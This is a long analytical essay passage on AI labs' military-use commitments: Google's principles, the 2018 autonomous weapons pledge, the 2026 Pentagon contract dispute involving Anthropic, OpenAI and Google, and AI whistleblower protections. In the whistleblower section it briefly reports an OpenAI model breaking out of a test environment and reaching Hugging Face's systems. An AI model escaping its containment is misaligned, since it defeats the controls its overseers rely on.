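Google called its principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research, products and business decisions. It said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury to people. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". When judging other uses, it would consider whether it was building a custom tool for the customer or supplying a general-purpose one.

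Google's principles seem to have influenced at least one large decision. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so it may have had little chance of winning the contract alone.

But the list of excluded uses in Google's *AI Principles* was company policy, and Google could change it without asking the staff who had fought for it. By 2024 the list ended with a warning that it "may evolve".

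### Who signed the weapons pledge?

The Future of Life Institute launched the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge on 18 July 2018 at an AI conference in Stockholm. Some of its signatories had already asked the United Nations to consider regulating these weapons. According to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), the pledge was their first individual promise not to develop them.

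The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) launched with signatures from more than 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). It remains open for signature, and more than half of its 5,218 signatures were added after the launch.

DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed. Elon Musk, who sat on the institute's board, also signed (Fortune, 2018). Other individual signers included Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Google DeepMind, University College London and the Canadian robot maker Clearpath signed as organisations.

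Google is not on the list of organisations that signed, and neither are Microsoft, Amazon or Palantir, the companies that carried on with Maven. Musk signed as an individual, but his companies SpaceX and Tesla are not on the list. Most of the businesses that signed were small, and few would have had a chance to sell such a weapon.

### What the signers agreed to refuse

Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In the announcement, Conn explained that the term did not cover the drones of the time, which people controlled, or systems that only defended against other weapons.

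On that definition, a signer could have worked on Maven, because a person still decided whether to attack. But that person's role can become very small. One officer told Manson that he approved the software's suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A signer could help build such a system without breaking the pledge, as long as a person gave the approval.

Google's principles were broader in some ways and looser in others:

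| Work for a military customer | Google's principles of 2018 | Weapons pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Software that picks out objects in drone footage for analysts | Google said it would not have bid for Maven | Allowed |
| An armed drone that fires only when a person decides | Excluded | Allowed |
| A drone that chooses and attacks people by itself | Excluded | Excluded |
| A general-purpose model that the customer might use in such a drone | Google would weigh the likely uses | Depends on the meaning of "support" |

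### Does selling a general-purpose model count as support?

The promise not to "participate" is fairly clear. It covers an engineer who writes the software that lets a drone choose its own targets. The promise not to "support" such weapons must cover something more, possibly investment. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* page lists investment firms, universities and the Sisters of St. Francis among the signers. These groups were unlikely to build a weapon, but they could put money into a company that does.

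Selling AI models is a harder case. Suppose a company sells the same language model to hospitals, banks and an army, and the army uses it to write the control software for an autonomous drone. The company has broken the pledge if any help counts as support, but by that standard so has the firm that sold the army its laptops. If only deliberate help counts, the company can keep the pledge by choosing not to ask how its customers use the model.

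A more sensible reading is that signers must not supply something when they know, or could easily find out, that the customer will use it for such a weapon. A company that took this reading seriously would ask military customers about their plans and forbid this use in its contracts. But the text requires neither step, and a signer could sincerely defend a looser reading.

The pledge covers developing a weapon as well as using it. In 2026 a DeepMind researcher told a reporter that models like Gemini were too large and slow to run inside a drone, but helping to design the drone could still break the pledge.

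### What if a signer's employer builds one?

The text contains no duty to resign, object or tell anyone. On the narrowest reading, signers who learn that their employer is building an autonomous weapon only have to refuse to take part, so someone who works on the company's spam filter could carry on as before. A broad reading would require that person to leave, because all the company's profitable products help to pay for its weapons.

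The narrow reading is probably right for the spam engineer, since the pledge would otherwise forbid signers to work for almost any large company with a weapons division, but it is much less convincing for senior staff. If a company knowingly sold a model for use in an autonomous weapon, whoever led the model's development could hardly claim not to have supported the weapon, and an executive who approved the sale would be taking part in the trade. The most influential signers, such as Hassabis and Dean, therefore have the heaviest obligations under the pledge and the most to lose by keeping it.

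### No monitor, no end date and no way out

Nobody is responsible for checking whether signers keep the pledge. Its text does not describe a complaints procedure or a penalty, and people join by filling in a form. The list of organisations repeats two companies and has one entry that reads only "founder", so it seems nobody checked even the names very carefully.

The pledge has no fixed term either, but it appears to be a stopgap until governments act. The signers call for international norms and laws against the weapons, and continue, "These currently being absent, we opt to hold ourselves to a high standard." Kraus notes that more than a decade of efforts at the United Nations has not produced even an agreed definition of autonomy, so people who signed in 2018 have no good reason to think the promise has expired.

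Some signers may have changed their minds, perhaps because they now think that democracies need these weapons to deter an attack. The pledge includes no way to withdraw, so they can either announce that they have changed their minds and face the criticism, or say nothing and remain on the list. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of the listed signers still believe in the pledge.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also wanted to stigmatise the weapons, and the signers hoped to encourage lawmakers to reach an international agreement. A long list of famous names could help with both aims, even if nobody enforced the pledge. But stigma among researchers restrains a company only if those researchers act on it when the company changes its policy.

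### The DeepMind letter of 2024

DeepMind's leaders had earlier received a stronger promise than the pledge. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, it promised them never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to TIME. The independent ethics board they hoped would oversee this met only once. They tried to win more autonomy in 2021 and failed, and in 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI team.

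DeepMind had signed the weapons pledge as an organisation, but another part of Google decided who could buy DeepMind's work. Google's cloud business was selling software that included DeepMind's technology to governments and armed forces, including Israel's defence ministry. One DeepMind employee told TIME, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more."

In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter against these contracts. They asked its leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and to set up a body to prevent such use in future. In the passages TIME quoted, they appealed to DeepMind's mission and Google's AI principles, not to the weapons pledge. This made sense because they objected to all military use, while the pledge covers only one kind of weapon.

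Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, responded to the letter at a staff meeting in June. She said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that customers of the cloud business had to obey that business's terms of service. Four people told TIME that by August Google had done none of the three things the letter asked for.

The signers made up about 5% of DeepMind's staff, roughly the same share of Google's staff as had signed the Maven petition, so the level of support does not explain why one protest succeeded and the other failed. The Maven protesters had a single contract to oppose, and their resignations made the news. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports another explanation from an engineer who had resigned over Maven. The engineer said that Google had since shut down many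 internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise, and that layoffs across the industry had weakened them further.

### Google drops its weapons exclusion

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Hassabis, who had signed the pledge, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and international bodies had since published common standards for it. They also said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that "democracies should lead", and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security".

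The competition argument is the strongest of these. If authoritarian states are building AI weapons, a democracy whose best companies refuse to help may be less able to defend itself. The argument about general-purpose technology is weaker, because the 2018 principles already dealt with general-purpose tools and still excluded weapons. Hassabis and Manyika did not mention weapons or explain why Google could not keep doing both. When a reporter asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson pointed to their post, according to Fortune (2025). Human Rights Watch accused the company of backtracking on its own principles in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025).

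Google kept some limits, saying it would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights and would assess whether the benefits of particular work substantially outweighed the risks. A manager could use that assessment to approve a weapon that the old rule would have excluded.

Hassabis did not break the pledge by helping to remove the exclusion, because a company can permit weapons work without doing any. But the change made the pledge more important, because a DeepMind engineer who refused to work on an autonomous weapon could no longer cite company policy, and the pledge was the clearest promise left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts that he still treated it as an existing commitment when he lobbied his colleagues in 2026.

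The signers who ran Google's AI work do not appear to have explained in 2025 how they would keep the promise without the policy. Hassabis's post did not mention the promise. He and Dean both stayed, and there is no sign that any prominent signer at Google resigned over the revision. Under the narrow reading, none of them had to resign, since Google had not publicly asked anyone to build an autonomous weapon.

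There also appears to be no confirmed case, up to the end of 2025, of a signing organisation building such a weapon. That is only weak evidence that they all kept their word, because military projects are often secret. Maven's budget is classified, and for years reporters could not use freedom of information requests to learn about it. A company might also break the pledge without knowing it. Google staff told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of how government customers used its cloud. In 2026 Google accepted terms that let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful use", and employees who had signed the pledge had to decide what they had meant by "support".

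## Did the promises hold when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use in 2026?

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed frontier labs to let it use their models for anything the law allowed. Anthropic refused. OpenAI signed a deal that it said contained safeguards, and Google signed one with weaker safeguards about two months later. Several of Google's most senior researchers had promised in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons, so the demand tested individuals' promises as well as companies'. No other episode has tested these promises so directly, although Google's decision is harder to interpret because it had already seen how the government treated Anthropic.

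### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for this work, but its contract still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, under which the supplier sets no limits of its own.

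Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. That designation lets the government exclude suppliers whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on non-military work.

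This last threat was probably the most dangerous, because Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon and Google, which both work for the government. When Anthropic refused, it could not know whether they would cut it off, as one commenter on *Why I Left Google DeepMind* pointed out. They didn't, and Hegseth later dropped the demand that contractors stop using Claude altogether. But on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its own staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic told a court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

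The refusal hurt Anthropic, which had supplied the armed forces for two years and was willing to continue. Its limit on autonomous weapons resembled the 2018 pledge, although Anthropic does not appear to have cited the pledge in its defence.

### Two courts, two answers

On 9 March Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because the government had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures before her later that month and struck them down on 27 August. Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) reported that she ruled the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to allow the two uses. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

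The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, and in April it declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation, two to one.

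The majority relied partly on how Claude works. Anthropic trains and configures the model to decline some tasks, and it had more than once declined government users' requests as a result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation that was already under way. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quoted the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. The judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions about AI.

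Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' defence work.

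### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had told staff he was seeking a contract with the same safety limits as Anthropic's, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. OpenAI said afterwards that the deal protected both limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

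In late April, Google signed an agreement covering classified work, so outsiders know the terms only from press reports, which *Why I Left Google DeepMind* quotes at length.

| Company | General rule | Autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (the contract it refused to change) | The Pentagon may use Claude outside two prohibited areas | Prohibited | Anthropic could hold the Pentagon to the contract |
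| OpenAI (27 February) | Lawful use, with safeguards | OpenAI says the deal protects against both | Disputed; critics say the limits amount to existing US law |
| Google (late April) | "Any lawful government purpose" | The model "should not be used for" either without appropriate human oversight | The government; Google has no veto over lawful operations |

Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asked. Turner, who resigned over the contract, argues that "should not" is not binding. Even if it were, the government would probably decide what counted as appropriate oversight. For example, the officer who approved Maven's suggested targets in quick succession could say that a human had overseen each one.

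It is also hard to tell whether a firm prohibition is being followed. Turner notes that Amodei still did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of an Iranian girls' school. Anthropic at least had a second safeguard in the model's own refusals, but that safeguard was what alarmed the judges.

Other companies accepted similar terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, named eight that had agreed to support the Pentagon in "all lawful use cases": Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses that the company thought wrong, but the Pentagon had many other models to choose from.

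### How staff responded

Google's staff began organising while Anthropic was still deciding. On 26 February Turner wrote in DeepMind's internal discussion channel that the industry should stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He privately invited them to sign a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. About 250 people signed within a day or two, asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that allowed mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without human oversight.

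The petitioners wrote in a footnote that many of them also opposed warrantless surveillance of people in other countries, but that they had left this out to improve their chances. Turner later regretted the omission because he thought they should not have given up part of what they wanted before negotiations began.

"We Will Not Be Divided", the open letter to the leaders of Google and OpenAI, appeared at about the same time. By the evening of 26 February it had more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Nearly 900 people eventually signed, so most must have joined after that first evening. The organisers verified signers but let them hide their names from the public. OpenAI announced its deal on 27 February. The signers had asked the leaders to keep refusing permission for the two disputed uses,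 so whether OpenAI ignored them depends on whether its safeguards prevent those uses.

In March employees of both companies, signing in a personal capacity, filed an amicus brief (advice to a court from outsiders) in support of Anthropic. Eighteen of them worked at DeepMind, and Turner says he recruited eight of those, including Dean. It was unusual for a senior executive like Dean to side publicly with a competitor against the government, and signing the brief was the boldest thing any prominent signer of the 2018 pledge at Google is known to have done before the deal.

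But someone can support Anthropic's right to refuse without promising to refuse themselves. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and it was later one of the eight companies Michael named.

The brief did have an effect on the Pentagon, though not on Google. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven in 2018 and its researchers had signed the brief. They worried Google might pull out again. This suggests the Maven revolt still had some influence eight years later. It may have delayed the deal, but it could also have encouraged Google to accept looser terms to look reliable.

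The last attempt was a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified AI work. The signers warned that "these systems can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). More than 600 people had signed when the letter became public on 27 April. Turner thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong limit, but he signed because he preferred it to having no limit.

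Google went ahead with the deal almost immediately and never announced it to its staff. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 one night. The International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the letter's organisers said "Maven is not over" and promised to continue.

The 600 signers were about 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 people employed by Google's parent company, whereas the Maven letter attracted about 5% of Google's full-time staff. This is not quite a fair comparison, because the 2026 organisers concentrated on people who worked on AI. But Google had also become harder for employees to pressure. In 2018 it risked bad publicity and some resignations if it continued with Maven, and it could leave the project without losing much. By 2026 it had just watched the government try to cut a competitor off from its customers and suppliers.

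### Turner's appeal to the signers of 2018

Turner doubted that petitions would be enough, so he concentrated on Dean, who had written publicly against using AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Turner reasoned that Dean had in a sense "already agreed to quit" by signing the 2018 pledge.

Turner knew that Pichai could easily deflect a demand with no details, so he used his holiday to write a 25-page proposal for Dean to take to Pichai. Under the proposal, Google would require human control over each use of force and refuse to use bulk data to profile people who weren't already under investigation. If a government insisted on lawful-use terms, Google would ask to see the legal memoranda that made each use lawful and turn down any use that failed Google's own standards.

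Under Turner's plan, a seven-person board under the chief scientist would review contracts. The board could not block them, but Google would have to tell its AI staff once a year about each time managers had overruled it. To make the plan easier to accept, Turner gave the cloud business two of the seats and capped delays at ten days. A legal expert on military AI told him the plan was "actually pretty good".

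He met Dean for lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the board, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who had also signed the pledge. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. The senior staff never gave him an answer.

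Turner also sought help outside Google. On 25 February he attended a conference in Paris held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Stuart Russell, who chairs the association's steering committee, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, and Turner had once worked in his laboratory. Russell agreed to seek a statement supporting Anthropic and told the conference that the association would probably poll its members. On stage he called the Pentagon's behaviour an "extortion racket". But when Turner asked what Google and OpenAI should do, Russell replied that taking the same stand seemed to be up to them.

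The association never held the poll or issued the statement. Its interim director first told Turner that there was too little time before the deadline, and later that Anthropic had already made its position clear. Yoshua Bengio, another signer of the pledge, declined through his office to make a statement and gave no reason.

Neither man broke the 2018 pledge by staying silent, because neither was selling the Pentagon a model. Turner's fairer complaint is that people who had made the issue their cause said little when a government was forcing a decision about it. The association had also encouraged people to pay for membership so they could vote in a poll it then dropped.

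### How far to trust the account

All this comes from one participant, Turner, who had spent months campaigning for an outcome he did not get. He chose not to quote private conversations, so he leaves out what Dean said at lunch, and he warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private exchanges. Dean, Russell and the association do not appear to have answered him publicly. Press reports support the parts that outsiders could observe, including the petition, the Pentagon's hesitation and the main terms of the contract.

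Turner's most serious charge, that Dean never threatened to leave, is an inference. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, the shorter version of his story, Turner says he is "comfortable guessing" this because otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits. The guess is reasonable but not strong. Dean might have made the threat and failed, if Pichai didn't believe him or feared the government more. Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposed terms, in which case Google could have avoided the deal only by walking away.

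Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was kinder to Dean in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. He argued that Dean had gone further than almost anyone else and should not be blamed before people who did nothing. He was harsher on Hassabis for insisting that DeepMind's principles had not changed.

### Did the signers at Google break their pledge?

Turner argues that the pledge was broken, or at least appears to have been. In his view, people support autonomous weapons when they build the best model they can for an armed force that wants such weapons, under a contract that gives up any right to restrict the model's use. Google does not know that the Pentagon will use its models for autonomous weapons, but Turner replies that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility".

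He is wrong on the narrowest reading of "support", because nobody has shown that Google's model has helped to build or run an autonomous weapon. But a signer who took the promise seriously would need some way to find out, and Google signed away much of its ability to do that. Its managers assured staff that it was only offering access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms. Turner guesses that for classified work this means servers inside a sealed military network, where Google could see nothing. If he is right, Dean and Hassabis could no longer check whether they were keeping their promise, which was a good reason for them to object before Google signed.

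Turner thought that signers who remained had three honest options: explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer held it, or resign. This request is fair even to those who read the pledge narrowly, because explaining their position would have been a small burden. No prominent signer at Google appears to have given such an explanation.

Dean left Google in August. The same month, Hassabis moved from full control of DeepMind to being its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company. Neither change looks much like a protest. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reports that Pichai said Dean was leaving on good terms, and that Google is investing in Dean's new company. Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that the recent departures from DeepMind had several causes, including large offers from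 competitors, low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Dean, a signer, left three months after the deal without publicly connecting his departure to it, so he put very little pressure on Google by leaving.

### The case for staying, and for supplying the government

Hassabis made much of the case for working with governments in an interview after Google removed its weapons exclusion in 2025. He said that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could assume democratic values would win. He also said Google's principles had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

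He had also become sceptical of rules fixed in advance. After failing to win legal independence for DeepMind, he told his biographer that it was unrealistic to set firm limits years ahead, because people would probably set them in the wrong places. He preferred to earn the trust of Google's leaders and have a say when a safety question arose. His argument is a serious objection to pledges in general. The signers of 2018 could not have foreseen models like Gemini, and a rule written for drones may suit such models badly.

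Turner answers that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. He also asks what the seat at the table achieved, since the contract contained no binding concession to the staff who had objected. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and Google's ethics review did precede its withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest in February. But outsiders can't see this kind of influence, so employees who are told to trust it can't know whether it works. Hassabis had also signed a commitment to a bright line himself, and if he had come to think it was in the wrong place, he could have said so.

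In the government's defense, the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter a crucial technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. The appeals court's majority took a similar view. If every leading lab refused the same lawful use, a few unelected executives would in effect be making military policy.

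This is a good reason for a government to avoid depending on one supplier, and perhaps to choose another. It is a much weaker reason to punish a company that declines or to think an individual engineer must help. Someone can accept that elected officials decide how a country fights and still refuse to build its weapons. Limiting the government to lawful uses also offers less protection than it seems to. Turner points out that legislators wrote the surveillance laws without AI in mind, so an agency might lawfully use a model to profile people on a scale that nobody had considered.

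In a more cynical defence, one commenter on *Why I Left Google DeepMind* suggested that a company might do more good by agreeing to everything and then complying badly. Turner replied that Google had promised to adjust its safety systems to suit the military, and that he couldn't think of anyone in its chain of command who would want to stall.

### What did the constraining?

Any constraint on the use of a model came from a company's leadership, acting through a contract. Amodei had the authority to refuse, and Anthropic had written its two limits into an agreement that the Pentagon couldn't change without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic's executives may also have expected trouble from their own staff if they gave in, but that is hard to judge from outside. Either way, an employer was restraining a customer, so the case doesn't show that employees could restrain an employer that wanted the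 deal.

Google is the better test of that, and its staff failed. They had a petition, a cross-company letter, a court brief and a second letter, and one of the company's top executives publicly sympathised with them. They seem to have made the Pentagon hesitate for a few weeks, but Google still signed, on terms that Turner considers weaker than OpenAI's.

Some people left, including Turner, whose last day was 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security at Google, also resigned, saying management had "lost its moral compass". He told colleagues that he was a pacifist and had decided long ago not to work for armed forces engaged in offensive warfare, according to Business Today (2026). In the summer Turner knew of nobody else who had left over the deal, but by August "multiple employees" had publicly cited it as their reason for leaving, according to Axios' *Google's AI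 leadership shuffle* (2026). None of these departures is known to have changed the contract.

Nobody prominent appears to have cited the 2018 pledge as their own reason for refusing to do something. Turner used it to argue that Dean and Hassabis should act, but he described his own decision as a matter of conscience, saying he found he could not do any more work once Google had signed. Mayrhofer is probably the clearest case of an internalised norm in the dispute. He gave up his job to keep a rule he had set for himself years earlier, and he seems to have done so without needing a pledge.

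## What did the 2024 right-to-warn letter change?

Google's staff could argue publicly about the Pentagon contract because newspapers had described its terms. An employee who sees an alarming test result inside a frontier lab usually can't do the same, because the result is confidential and the company may punish anyone who reveals it. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, signed by thirteen people in June 2024, asked employers to let staff talk about such dangers.

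### OpenAI's exit agreements

The letter followed a scandal at OpenAI. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2024). People who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

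OpenAI was threatening to take away pay that people had already earned, and the secrecy kept former staff from warning anyone thinking of joining.

Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and it "should never have been something we had in any documents", according to posts reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May the company told former employees it would not cancel any vested units and released most of them from their non-disparagement terms. Outsiders could not easily check who was still bound, because the original terms forbade people to say so.

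The clause could have silenced people even if OpenAI never cancelled any shares, because a company has no need to take shares away if nearly everyone signs for fear of losing them. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign before he could know that OpenAI would back down. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), written by three advocates of stronger whistleblower law, attributes the company's retreat to media coverage and says that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. OpenAI backed down twelve days before the letter appeared, so the letter did not cause the retreat.

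### What the signers asked for

Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either lab to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signers wanted companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk. Companies would also promise not to punish such criticism by interfering with any "vested economic benefit". This wording covers excluding critics from share sales as well as cancelling their shares. Exclusion could hurt a critic financially because frontier labs have mostly been private companies, whose employees can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale.

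They also asked for a way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, with anonymity that staff could verify for themselves. They wanted companies to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.

The last request was the hardest for a company to accept. The signers wanted employers to promise not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. But they did not say who would decide whether a process had failed. An employee might decide it had after two weeks without an answer, while the company was still investigating.

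The signers did not promise to report anything themselves, so one who later found a dangerous result and kept quiet would not have broken their word. The letter therefore can't show whether they had internalised a duty to speak out.

### Dangers that break no law

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks the signers feared were not yet regulated. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the problem with the OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. If an engineer had warned a government agency beforehand that the environment might not contain the model, the warning would have described a danger but possibly not a crime. It is unclear whether the law would have protected the engineer.

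The United States has no single whistleblower law. One federal statute protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they are government employees. Private-sector workers are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of legal violations. Nuclear and airline workers have protections written for their industries, as *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* points out, but AI workers have no federal equivalent.

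### What the companies did

In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which gave staff an anonymous hotline and recognised their right to report to government agencies. The same month, Anthropic promised in its safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. But in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI, of the seven AI companies it assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy. Job applicants can't find out how a company treats employees who report a danger if it hasn't published its policy.

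None of these policies clearly protects people who publish confidential information, which was the last of the signers' requests. The November 2026 dispute over confidentiality rules at DeepMind's London office suggests that open criticism is also still difficult there.

A reporting channel also helps only if someone acts on the reports. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives dismissed safety warnings before the break-ins of 2026. If that is accurate, employees were able to raise their concerns, but the company went ahead anyway. The signers had asked for access to regulators and an independent organisation partly because they didn't trust companies to judge such warnings alone.

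### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to the rewards the SEC pays informants. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against the company.

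The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC. Sayidali and colleagues stress that imposing a silencing agreement breaks this rule even if nobody enforces the agreement. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule, one of which led to an $18 million penalty.

This is a better remedy for the problem OpenAI's staff had faced than a law that only makes such agreements unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The report found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when courts would not enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. However, the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities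 law. An engineer worried about a test environment could use it only by arguing, for example, that the company had misled investors about its safety.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 to fill this gap, with sponsors from both parties. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any company involved in commerce, not just frontier labs. They could report a breach of federal law related to AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that they were right.

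An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. Companies could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

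Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judged in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill already met most of the requirements for strong legislation, but they proposed five categories of amendments. One category concerns who the bill covers. They note that it would not protect unpaid academics and other outside testers, although labs rely on outsiders to find dangerous behaviour and can cut off their access.

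The bill also might not have helped Kokotajlo. It protects people who provide information, and he was at risk because he refused to sign a contract. Doubling his back pay would not have helped him, since he had resigned and was owed no wages. His lawyers would have had to persuade a court that the threat to his shares was retaliation for a protected report. Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding a sentence that explicitly defines taking back equity as unlawful retaliation.

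A smaller flaw is that the definition of danger, read literally, covers a company's failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. An engineer who went to a regulator before any manager knew about the problem might have to argue that the company should already have noticed it.

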